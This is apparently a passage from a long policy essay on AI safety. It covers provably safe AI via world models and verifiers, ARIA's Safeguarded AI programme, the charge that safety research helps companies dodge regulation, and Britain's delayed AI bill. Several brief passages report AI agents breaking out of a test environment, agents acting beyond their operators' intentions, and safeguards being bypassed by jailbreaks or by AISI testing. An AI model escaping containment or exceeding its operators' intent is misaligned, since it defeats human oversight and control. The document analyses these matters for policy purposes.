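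Developers could keep releasing systems below such a limit and learning from them, and alignment researchers would get stronger models each time the limit rose. But developers would need some confidence in their safety measures before they built a system above the limit, and they could not count on that system's release to provide that confidence. The signatories of the 2023 letter also wanted confidence to come before development.

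## Is mathematically verified AI close enough to wait for?

A mathematical proof could give developers confidence in a system before they release it. Tests show only how a system behaves in the cases people try. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that ChatGPT was evaluated in detail for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A proof can cover every case, including those nobody has thought of, as long as its assumptions hold.

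### World model, specification and verifier

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", a paper by 17 researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes an approach with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification in the modelled world, and produces a proof that others can check. If a full proof is out of reach, the verifier may instead put an upper limit on the chance that the system will break the specification.

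Suppose a computer controls the pump that fills a water tank. In the world model, households draw between 2 and 5 litres a minute, and the pump adds 10 litres a minute when it is on. The specification requires the tank to hold between 20 and 80 litres at the end of every minute. The computer turns the pump on for the next minute if the tank holds less than 50 litres, and off otherwise.

If the tank starts a minute with 20 to 50 litres, the pump is on and the level rises by 5 to 8 litres, so the tank ends the minute with 25 to 58 litres. If it starts with 50 to 80 litres, the pump is off and the level falls by 2 to 5 litres, so it ends with 45 to 78. Either way the level stays between 20 and 80 litres, and the same reasoning applies to every later minute. Testing could not prove this, because households can draw water in endlessly many patterns.

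A similar proof can cover a controller that nobody understands. To keep this tank within its limits, the pump only has to be on below 25 litres and off above 72. Between those levels, a neural network could switch it on or off freely. The tank would be safe if the verifier showed that the network always followed those two rules, or if a simple program overrode the network whenever it didn't. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise do not require anyone to understand how the AI works.

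The proof depends on the assumption that no more than 5 litres a minute leave the tank. If a pipe bursts and 15 litres a minute drain away, a tank holding 45 litres will fall below 20 in just over five minutes, even with the pump running. The proof is still correct, but it no longer applies to the tank because its assumption is false.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this problem. If the chance that the world model is wrong is at most *ε* at each step, a system with a proof of safety for *n* steps will really be safe with a probability of at least

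(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

If the chance of a burst pipe is one in a million each minute, the formula guarantees a 99.9% chance of safety over a day, but only 59% over a year.

### Modelling people and defining harm

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues think that may be impossible for an AI system that deals with people or the whole economy, and suggest that AI could write the model or learn it from data. The model could allow for a range of behaviour, like the 2 to 5 litres in the tank example, instead of predicting exactly what each person will do. The verifier would then have to show that the system was safe across the whole range. But a realistic range for a chatbot's users would include people who misuse harmless-looking answers, so a strict verifier might reject every useful chatbot.

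Some critics think the world is too complex to model accurately enough for a safety proof. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI could only threaten humanity by carrying out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate models are possible. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a safety proof has to cover every plan an attacker might try, and the attacker needs only one to work. They add that all safety methods rely on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. For example, an inspector who reads the tank's model can ask what happens if a pipe bursts.

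Writing the specification can be just as hard. A limit on the water in a tank is easy to express in mathematics, but a ban on harmful advice is not. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could instead require that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to tell what it believes.

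*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that anyone could prove in advance that a real AGI would stay close to its original goal. He thought such a proof might be possible only for an imaginary design that needed an infeasible amount of computing power.

### What people have proved so far

The best-known proofs are about conventional software. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives the example of seL4, the small core of an operating system. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, and probably more, because proofs have tended to become disproportionately harder as programs grow. But verified software can be very secure. In an American military research programme that ended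 in 2017, expert attackers could not break into verified flight-control software, including software for a crewed helicopter.

AI is making proofs easier to produce. A proof can be extremely hard to find, but it is easy to check. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes a proof checker that is only 300 lines long. Developers can therefore let an AI they don't trust search for proofs, and rely on the checker to reject bad ones. AI can also shorten the search by dividing a problem into parts. A 40-step proof with two options at each step has about a trillion possibilities, but if the AI can split it into two separate 20-step proofs, there are only about two million.

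ARIA cites a 2025 test in which AI models had to write verified programs for 12,504 specifications. They succeeded in 82% of tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a compression library found on almost every computer, into a language suited to proofs. According to SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, the team proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also meet that specification, so the proof doesn't show that the program makes files smaller.

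None of these proofs is about a general-purpose AI model. Programmers can divide conventional software into small parts and prove things about each one, but a language model is a vast set of numbers produced by training. Tegmark and Omohundro consider language models too messy to verify easily, and expect that powerful verified systems will generally not be neural networks. They would use neural networks to discover useful methods, then have AI turn those methods into conventional code with a proof attached. They admit that an AI may need to be an AGI before it can rewrite its own knowledge as code, and some researchers think that would be too late. They also propose having a second AI extract the code from the first one's network.

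### What changed in the UK's programme

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024. According to Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI*, a notice for the programme's first funding call, researchers would build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The gatekeeper would offer guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA hoped successful demonstrations would persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

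The programme at first followed this plan. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that by April 2025 nine teams were working on applications of the mathematics to safety-critical uses. But that November ARIA cancelled an £18 million competition to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the programme had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs.

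ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids. It had wanted to show that people could use powerful AI through a system with safety guarantees, at much less risk than through a general-purpose chatbot. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A system with safety guarantees gives little protection if people can get equally dangerous AI without them.

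Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, gave another reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026. She wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Its call for proposals set out eight-week cycles, in which teams build and verify a component for six weeks, outside experts attack it for a week, and the teams spend the last week reviewing what went wrong.

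The programme is due to end in late 2027. As of early December 2026, ARIA's page described the eight projects but gave no results from them. It did report that an earlier team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. That is useful groundwork but far from a guarantee for a general-purpose AI.

These changes are stronger evidence about the first two premises of the argument for waiting than about the mathematics. Dangerous capability arrived sooner than the programme's designers expected, and they became less confident that the world would adopt their solution in time. The changes do not show that the mathematics failed, and ARIA says it is as convinced as ever by the programme's vision.

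### What computer science rules out

Better tools will not remove all of the difficulty. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a 2017 proof that checking even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete. In the worst case, every known method for solving such problems becomes impractically slow as the network grows. Each unit in such a network either passes on a signal or outputs zero, so a network with 30 units can have about a billion combinations of active and inactive units. One with 300 units can have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a checker may have to consider a large share of them.

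The limit is stricter for programs in general. Many questions about what a program will do are undecidable, meaning that no method can answer them correctly for every program. For example, no checker can always tell whether a program will ever cause harm. A programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, causes harm if the result is "safe", and does nothing if the result is "harmful", so the checker would be wrong either way.

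Both results are about the worst case, which engineers can often avoid. They proved seL4 secure, even though no method works for every program, because they had to verify only one program and could design it with the proof in mind. A verifier can also reject any system it cannot prove safe. This excludes some safe systems, but it removes the need to decide correctly whether every system is safe. Großmann accepts that the results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. The results do rule out a universal test that could certify any AI system for any use.

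A proof also can't cover dangers that its specification leaves out. ARIA's cybersecurity projects exclude attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems or tamper with a supplier's software. ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that its proofs could prevent.

### Großmann's case against waiting

Gerrit Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues that alignment fails as a complete solution at three stages. The first is deciding what AI should be aligned with. People's values conflict and change over time, and AI itself may change them. For example, people who talk to AI agents every day may become more willing to let the agents make decisions.

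He argues that even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation, because verification has limits and because very rare failures add up when people use a system on a huge scale.

Finally, AI systems may cause harm together, or through their effects on society, even if each one meets its target. Großmann describes a study of software that predicts where crime will happen. Police sent to an area recorded more crime there, so the software sent still more police, even though the records were accurate wherever police were present.

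He objects that the guarantees of guaranteed safe AI depend on the specification and the world model, and that an accurate world model is a lot to assume in an open, changing environment. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantees are conditional but disagree with him about how often people will be able to meet the conditions.

Großmann's title is more sweeping than his argument. He uses "not solvable" to mean that nobody can give general guarantees across open-ended uses, and he says developers can achieve narrow, well-defined goals under restricted conditions. Those narrow guarantees could still prevent serious harm. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, a verified barrier might have contained them without any proof about the agents' goals, but only if it covered the route they took and staff had set it up correctly.

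He concludes that waiting for a solution that "may never come" could delay measures people already need. His argument also counts against pausing until researchers have solved alignment. He criticises MIRI for proposing such a pause, because the proposal treats alignment as a problem that can be solved once and for all. If he is right that it can't be, the pause would never end.

### Proof as a requirement

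Tegmark and Omohundro use the prospect of verification to argue for a stricter rule. They want governments to require makers of powerful computer hardware to ensure that their machines run only code that carries a proof of meeting agreed safety standards. Like Gary Marcus, they compare this to the approval of medicines. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that, above some level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe.

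If governments introduced Tegmark and Omohundro's requirement today, it would work much like a pause. Developers could not supply a proof for their general-purpose models, because nobody has written an adequate specification for those models to meet.

A government could instead cite the same prospect to postpone rules until proofs were available. This would be reasonable for a detailed standard on verified firewalls, since the tools are improving quickly and ARIA's projects should produce results by the end of 2027. But the prospect of proofs is a poor reason to postpone all rules on general-purpose AI. In September 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro argued that provably safe AGI would "soon be technically feasible". AI has become much better at proving things about programs, as they predicted, but this does not supply the missing specification or world model.

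They also expect that a legal requirement would prompt companies to invest heavily in safety research, much as drug regulation leads companies to pay for clinical trials. If they are right, a government that waited for the proofs before imposing the requirement would delay the proofs.

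## Does safety research itself help companies avoid rules?

Some critics think safety research helps AI companies avoid rules whether or not it ever makes AI safe. A company might use a safety technique to get around an existing law, or cite its safety work to argue against a new one. The critics' evidence sometimes shows that a company wanted to avoid a rule, or that it succeeded, but often shows only that the company had the opportunity.

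### Getting around existing laws

Yew and Judge (2025) give the most detailed version of this charge in *Anti-Regulatory AI*. They build on legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 study of Napster and other file-sharing networks, whose developers had designed their software to get around copyright law. Wu called this avoidance, and contrasted it with efforts to change the law, mainly by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that AI companies can use protective technology both to avoid the law and to change it.

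Yew and Judge's examples of avoidance involve privacy and copyright. In 2018 Google and Mastercard agreed to share encrypted data to find out whether people who saw an advertisement online later bought the product in a shop. The encryption let the companies match their records, and Google said that neither it nor its partners could see the other's identifying information about users. Privacy laws generally apply to information that identifies people, so a company can argue that they do not cover encrypted data, even if it uses that data to learn more about its customers. Yew and Judge show that companies could make this argument, but not that a court or regulator accepted it.

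Developers can also train models on synthetic data, which usually comes from other AI models. Companies promote it as a way to protect privacy and reduce bias, but it may also help them avoid copyright claims. The US Copyright Office has refused to protect an AI-generated work because it had no human author. Adobe says it designed its Firefly image generator to produce images that do not infringe copyright. Yet up to 14% of Firefly's training data may have come from Midjourney, another image generator, which was trained on real-world data.

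The evidence of intent is better for federated learning, in which a model trains on people's own devices and the devices send the company numerical updates instead of the underlying data. In 2021 the European Union was drafting its AI Act, which would require companies to meet standards for their training data and let regulators inspect it. Google told the European Commission that it could not always comply if it used federated learning, because it would never handle the data directly. It asked the Commission to give such privacy techniques priority over the data requirements. Google was openly citing a protective technique as a reason to relax a rule. It did not get all it wanted, as the final Act contains no explicit exemption for these techniques.

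### Offering safety work in place of a law

Yew and Judge think tests of AI models can help companies avoid new laws. Several companies have committed to adding safeguards if a test shows that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, and they describe the tests as rigorous enough to support these commitments. But when governments have considered regulation, the same companies have called the science of testing "nascent". OpenAI said so in 2023 and suggested that governments concentrate on improving the tests. The following year, Amodei wrote in response to a California bill on AI safety that the science's immaturity "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

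A test can be good enough for a voluntary commitment but not yet for a law, because a company can replace a flawed test faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But without a law, the company also decides when the science has matured. Amodei, a company leader, clearly used the state of safety research to argue against prescriptive legislation, though his words are not evidence that he wanted to avoid legislation forever. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, Amodei followed his September 2026 essay on pacing with a second that listed five things AI legislation should include.

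Google also asked in 2021 for the AI Act to exempt open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. The final Act exempts free and open-source AI systems, apart from some uses such as high-risk ones. This is the closest Yew and Judge come to showing an effect on a law, although the exemption might have passed without Google's request. The exemption is weak evidence about safety research, because companies defended open-source software mainly as a source of innovation.

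Yew and Judge use Constitutional AI as their example from alignment research. In this method, AI models supervise other models using written principles. The European Parliament's archive unit wrote in documents that the method "ensures" that an AI follows its constitutional rules. Yew and Judge worry that such language makes human oversight seem unnecessary, and that automated safety checks make it harder to decide who is liable when something goes wrong. The documents show that officials treated an imperfect technique as a guarantee, but they don't show that legislators dropped a rule because of it.

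Yew and Judge focus on what these techniques can do for a company beyond their advertised purpose. They don't judge companies' motives or claim that the techniques fail to protect people. A technique can protect people and also weaken a law, so evidence that it protects people doesn't fully answer their criticism.

### Asking for more evidence

Calls for further research can also delay a rule by raising the amount of evidence people expect before acting. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that policymakers need evidence, but warn that too high a standard leads them to systematically neglect some risks. They compare today's calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with similar language in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985.

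A rule can be worth having long before anyone proves that a danger is real. A rule that costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion in damage is worth the cost if the chance of that damage is above 5%. A government that waited until it was 95% sure of a danger would leave people unprotected against many risks that justified a rule.

Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, makes the same case for general readers, though another edition of the article names Casper as its author, so it is not an independent view. The article cites a study that found that 88% of AI faculty at a handful of prestigious universities had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. Across various industries, industry-funded research is more likely to reach conclusions that suit the industry. These findings are a good reason to examine AI research carefully, but they do not show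 that companies have distorted it.

Evidence of intent is better for the tobacco industry than for AI companies. S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco while the company was hiding evidence about smoking, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Hiscott cites no comparable admission from an AI company and notes that some AI leaders draw attention to the dangers of their own technology. They may do this partly to present themselves as the only people who can fix the problem.

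The article proposes that governments gather the missing evidence by requiring developers to register their models, document risky behaviour, report on their safeguards and monitor what happens after release. These rules would not limit what a company may build. A company's response to them would also be a rough test of its sincerity, because a company that wants better evidence before it accepts strict rules has little reason to oppose rules that would supply it, unless they are badly drafted or very expensive.

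### Better scores from stronger models

A company may also present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues tested how easily this could happen, using models that are now old. They combined each of dozens of models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a single capability score, weighting the tests to best capture the differences between models. They then checked how closely the capability scores correlated with the models' results on popular safety tests.

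On some tests, the models' safety rankings closely matched their capability rankings. The correlation was roughly 0.8 for a test of moral judgement and for one of truthfulness, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. Capability therefore accounts for about 64% of the variation in safety rankings on these tests, and a developer could improve its results just by building a stronger model. But stronger models also tended to know more about making weapons, which lowered their safety scores, and capability was a poor predictor of how well a model resisted jailbreaks.

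The study shows that companies had an opportunity to mislead people, not that any company intended to. A model that becomes more truthful as it becomes more capable has still improved, but when the two are highly correlated, the improvement is weak evidence that safety research is catching up with capability. A safety improvement between two equally capable models would be better evidence.

### Casper's case for stopping some alignment research

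Casper went much further in a 2026 interview with Shapira. He said he was fairly sure he would press a button to stop several kinds of alignment research if he had one, including automated alignment research, superalignment and scalable oversight (finding ways to supervise AI work that people cannot easily judge). Casper, who was about to become a professor of public policy at Harvard, also supports a pause and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5–10%.

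He thinks alignment helps only when the people in charge of an AI are responsible and well-meaning, and he expects most harm to come from other people or from AI's wider effects on society. His examples are the flattering GPT-4o update and two incidents in which xAI's Grok praised Hitler and later let users make nude images of real people. He says that by the end of 2023 researchers understood the first two problems well enough to prevent them, and that preventing the third required only basic limits on what users could do. For every catastrophe caused by well-meaning people following best practice, he expects 10 or 100 from people who ignore best practice or want to cause harm.

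Three incidents are too few to support a ratio like that, and all of them involved systems too weak to escape human control. But they show that companies don't always use the safety techniques they already have.

Casper also objects that alignment research gives companies a respectable reason to keep building. Companies can study how to make powerful systems obedient without asking whether to build them or who should control them. He says these research programmes are exactly what he would promote as safety work if he secretly wanted his company to deploy powerful systems more recklessly. His argument shows how a dishonest company could benefit, but it isn't evidence that existing companies have that motive.

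Casper thinks a more dangerous effect is that alignment could increase the total risk by making powerful AI seem safe enough to use more widely. The economist William Stanley Jevons similarly observed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines could increase total coal use by making steam power cheaper.

Whether safety research reduces the total risk depends partly on how many more systems companies deploy because of it. Suppose a company would deploy ten systems, each with a 2% chance of causing a serious accident, for an average of 0.2 accidents. If alignment research halves the risk from each system, the average falls to 0.1 if the company still deploys ten, and rises above 0.2 only if it deploys more than 20. But if the research only makes the systems look safer, every extra system the company deploys adds to the risk.

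The extra systems must also be a result of the research. If the company was going to deploy 30 systems anyway, the research has still halved the number of accidents. Casper finds it plausible that alignment has the effect Jevons described, but does not measure it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback may be an example, since this alignment method helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. Nobody knows how quickly companies would have found another way to make them useful.

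Casper would not stop all safety research. He exempts work that makes models less capable in dangerous areas, which he does himself. He also studies safeguards that keep working when someone tampers with a model whose weights are public.

### What alignment researchers believe

When Casper made a similar case in an earlier essay, Steven Byrnes, a technical alignment researcher, replied that hardly anyone in the field thinks a technical solution would be enough. He pointed out that alignment researchers often talk about regulation and competition, and that MIRI had moved from technical research to governance. Casper answered that he was judging the field by what people did, and that most people working on particular technical problems acted as if technology were enough. Byrnes thought this was circular, because it defined the field as the people doing technical work and then criticised them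 for doing it.

Byrnes is largely right about what researchers believe. Christiano and Carlsmith, for example, both favour restraining AI development. But a company's lobbyist may cite a promising result as a reason to delay regulation, even if the researcher who published it wants strict rules. Byrnes's reply is therefore a better defence of researchers than of companies.

He also argued that safety techniques are necessary but not sufficient, and compared them to the strictest kind of biological laboratory. Inventing these laboratories was worthwhile even though some scientists still study dangerous viruses in less secure ones. Some people can develop the precautions while others press for their use, and others can oppose the most dangerous experiments altogether. Casper agreed that alignment solutions should exist, but complained that leading companies and their allies give alignment more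 attention than its usefulness justifies.

Regulators also need safety research, because they can't require a safeguard that doesn't exist. If Casper and others succeed in making safeguards that survive tampering, a government could require them in models with public weights. Without such safeguards, it might have to choose between banning those models and accepting the danger. Even Yew and Judge, who want regulators to pay more attention to companies' incentives, say regulators need technical experts to check companies' claims.

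### Alignment as insurance

Alignment research may also be valuable because governments and companies may never agree to a pause. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used this argument in autumn 2026 to criticise a strategy he called "SURA", for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Its supporters want companies that take alignment seriously to stop building advanced AI even if their competitors continue. They also want employees of those companies, including alignment researchers, to resign, and countries to restrict AI without waiting for others.

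Alexander would most like a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he doubts it will happen. He calls the alternatives Plan C. In one version, the companies that care most about alignment build powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safer. They release it only when a less careful competitor is about to overtake them. Alexander fears that if those companies stop and their researchers leave, nobody will be able to carry out Plan C when the pause doesn't happen.

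An invented example shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global pause, and that people avoid catastrophe 85% of the time with a pause and 50% of the time without one. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 53.5%. Now suppose that resignations and unilateral halts would make a pause more likely, but would cut the chance of avoiding catastrophe without one to 40%. This strategy would have to raise the chance of a pause to more than 30% to be worthwhile. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe without a pause stayed at 50%, any increase in the chance of a pause would be a gain.

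Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the damage would be smaller than Alexander fears. He accepts that a global pause probably won't happen, which he calls Alexander's strongest point, and that Plan C would suffer if everyone followed SURA completely. But he expects moderate versions to help even without a pause, because resignations draw attention to the danger. He also thinks it is wrong to build something that might kill everyone, and rejects the excuse that someone else would build it otherwise.

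The value of the insurance depends on whether Plan C can work. Alexander gave a really good version of it at least a 90% chance of working. He started from his overall estimate of a 25% chance of doom and slightly more than halved it, because a really good Plan C would be much better than what he expects to happen. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect a company to solve alignment with a lead of 6–12 months.

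Plan C would also give a company a reason to keep building while calling its work a precaution. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, argues that the plan is in practice the same as openly trying to dominate AI, because in both cases the people building dangerous technology believe they are the good guys and so must build it first. Alexander replied that he would prefer a mutual pause, or failing that, a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*).

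Alexander does not use alignment research to argue against all regulation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* supports the agreement with China proposed in *AI 2040*, and the blog's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends compulsory registration and inspections for chip factories, their customers and data centres. Alexander opposes restrictions that one country adopts alone, mainly because its rivals might keep racing.

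A company might be able to pause and still protect itself if its competitors do not. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) suggests that one leading company stop its capability research and move the staff to alignment and product work. It could start training again if other companies did not follow. Irving doubts that companies would more readily promise to pause on condition that others join, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies rarely do.

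## Have governments funded safety research in place of binding rules?

Governments can also delay a rule by funding safety research themselves. Since 2023, several have founded institutes to study advanced AI while their plans for binding rules stalled. These governments appear to have funded research in place of rules, but establishing that requires evidence of four things.

- The government promised or proposed a binding rule.
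- It offered money for safety research or testing.
- The rule then lapsed.
- Officials connected the two, by giving the research as a reason to go without the rule.

If a government founds a safety institute and its AI bill fails, that is weak evidence that the institute replaced the law, unless other evidence connects the two. AI bills fail for many reasons, and many rich countries would fund some safety research anyway. Suppose half of all governments would found an institute whatever happened to their AI bill, and 60% of AI bills would fail whether or not there was an institute. Then 30% of governments would have an institute and no law by coincidence.

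Even if officials publicly cite safety research as a reason not to adopt binding rules, that shows only that they used it as a justification. A minister may cite the research when the real reason is harder to defend.

### The bill Britain promised

Before it won the July 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Rough, *AI safety*, House of Commons Library briefing, 2026). According to GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer, what's next for AI in the UK*, the new government planned to include an AI bill in that month's King's Speech, which sets out the laws ministers intend to pass, but dropped it at the last minute without giving a reason. The King said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models (UKTN, *King's Speech UK AI legislation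 plans explained*, 2024).

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded Britain's AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. It is a research institute whose main job is to test new models before and after their release. Because it was founded before Labour made its promise, it can't have been set up to compensate for breaking that promise.

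Ministers at first treated AISI and binding rules as parts of one plan. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cited press reports that the bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the BBC that a "statutory code" would require companies to share safety test data with the government and AISI, according to Steptoe's *The UK's AI Framework Still in Developmental Stages*.

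The bill was then delayed repeatedly. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it to align with the Trump administration. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told a parliamentary committee that even the consultation was rumoured to be late. The witness also expected the bill to be very narrow, because the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* records a Liberal Democrat peer's complaint, eighteen months after the promise, that the government had produced neither the consultation nor a draft bill. The 2026 King's Speech did not mention an AI bill, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*.

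The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers one new power to make regulations on AI safety, mainly about illegal AI-generated content. Rough found that they had not used the power by October 2026.

### What ministers said when asked about a law

The best evidence of a connection is in ministers' answers to Parliament. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, was asked in a written question how his department would ensure appropriate regulation of superintelligence. He replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AISI's role was to build an evidence base on the risks.

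When asked again in January, Narayan would not speculate about future legislation. His written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cited existing laws on data protection, competition and equality. He thought regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, with a medical regulator overseeing AI in medicine, for example. He said AISI's work "complemented" this approach, and gave much the same answer in February. In July a minister in the House of Lords answered a question about AI legislation by describing a "regulation for growth Bill" and AISI's research, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

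In a Lords exchange recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said AISI had found ways around the safeguards on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their public launch, and that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release anyway. He asked for a law that would let AISI delay or prevent such launches. The minister replied that AISI had tested both models and that the government had advised companies about the risks. More testing would not resolve the peer's concern, which was what happens when a company doesn't act on the results.

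In these exchanges, ministers responded to requests for a law by pointing to AISI's work. This is some evidence of substitution, but the ministers did not claim that AISI made the promised bill unnecessary. The word "complemented" suggests that they saw existing law as the main protection. Rough comes closer to describing substitution when she writes that, "in the absence of a new regulatory framework", the government focused on non-legislative approaches. However, she is a parliamentary researcher describing the government's approach, not a minister giving the reason for it.

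Ministers mostly described AISI as a source of evidence and did not promise that researchers would solve alignment. UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025) described the renamed institute's purpose as building scientific evidence to "help policymakers to keep the country safe". AISI had tested more than 30 leading models by December 2025, according to Hansard's *AI Safety* (2025). Gathering evidence can delay a rule even if nobody is optimistic about a technical solution. It can also continue indefinitely unless ministers decide in advance which findings would lead to a bill.

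### How much Britain spends

AISI's website has given its funding as £66 million a year. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the American equivalent receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget. This implies about $80 million for AISI, which is consistent with the website's figure.

Most of AISI's work is testing, which can show that a model is dangerous but does not make it safe. The Alignment Project, a grant programme that AISI launched in July 2025, comes closer to funding a promised solution. It began with £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million for alignment research. By February 2026 it had £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries. ARIA's £59 million for verified AI is additional to this.

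The Alignment Project fits the sequence better than AISI does, because the government announced it after promising the bill and while the bill was late. But officials presented it as support for a neglected field, not as an alternative to legislation. Some of the money came from companies that the bill would probably have covered. Anthropic backed the project from the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. A company can want more alignment research and also prefer grants to legal duties, so its donation is weak evidence of its motives.

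These sums are much smaller than what the industry spends. Meta spent about $72 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly data centres and computing equipment, which is equivalent to AISI's annual budget about every ten hours. The comparison is rough because data centres are not safety research, and companies do not publish comparable figures for safety.

The grants look much larger when compared with the size of the research field. If a researcher costs £150,000 a year, £27 million pays for 180 years of one researcher's work, and the field had only about 600 full-time people in 2025. The Alignment Project could therefore make a real difference to alignment research. But £27 million would still be a very small sum for a government that was relying on research to solve the problem before companies built something dangerous.

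### Pressure for a law in autumn 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 made it harder for the government to go without binding rules. On 7 September, Narayan (2026) told MPs in *Artificial intelligence update* that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. He also described AI agents that had acted beyond their operators' intentions, including in an incident that AISI had reported. His list of government actions did not include a frontier AI bill.

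The next day the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented a bill to prohibit superintelligent AI. The government refused to back it but said it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights then called for an AI bill. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported no movement towards one under Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. But the government had not formally dropped the idea. In a letter of 23 September to the chair of the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

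In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan said that the laws Parliament passed to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when it created an inspectorate of four people. He said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not rely on law alone.

The comparison supports having AISI, but it supports the missing bill more strongly. The factory inspectors had a law to enforce and a right to enter factories, whereas AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but it depends on developers' goodwill. It can also lose access for reasons outside its control. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026)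 reported in October that AISI had resumed testing after the United States blocked its access.

The government announced new plans alongside the speech, including changes to a cyber security bill. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans contained no new power, timetable or duty for developers, according to Woollacott (2026) in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

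MPs on the business committee reached a similar view in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls AISI's work "invaluable" but stresses that AISI is not a regulator. The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator, separate from AISI, with powers to pause high-risk training and delay or prohibit a release (summarised in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*).

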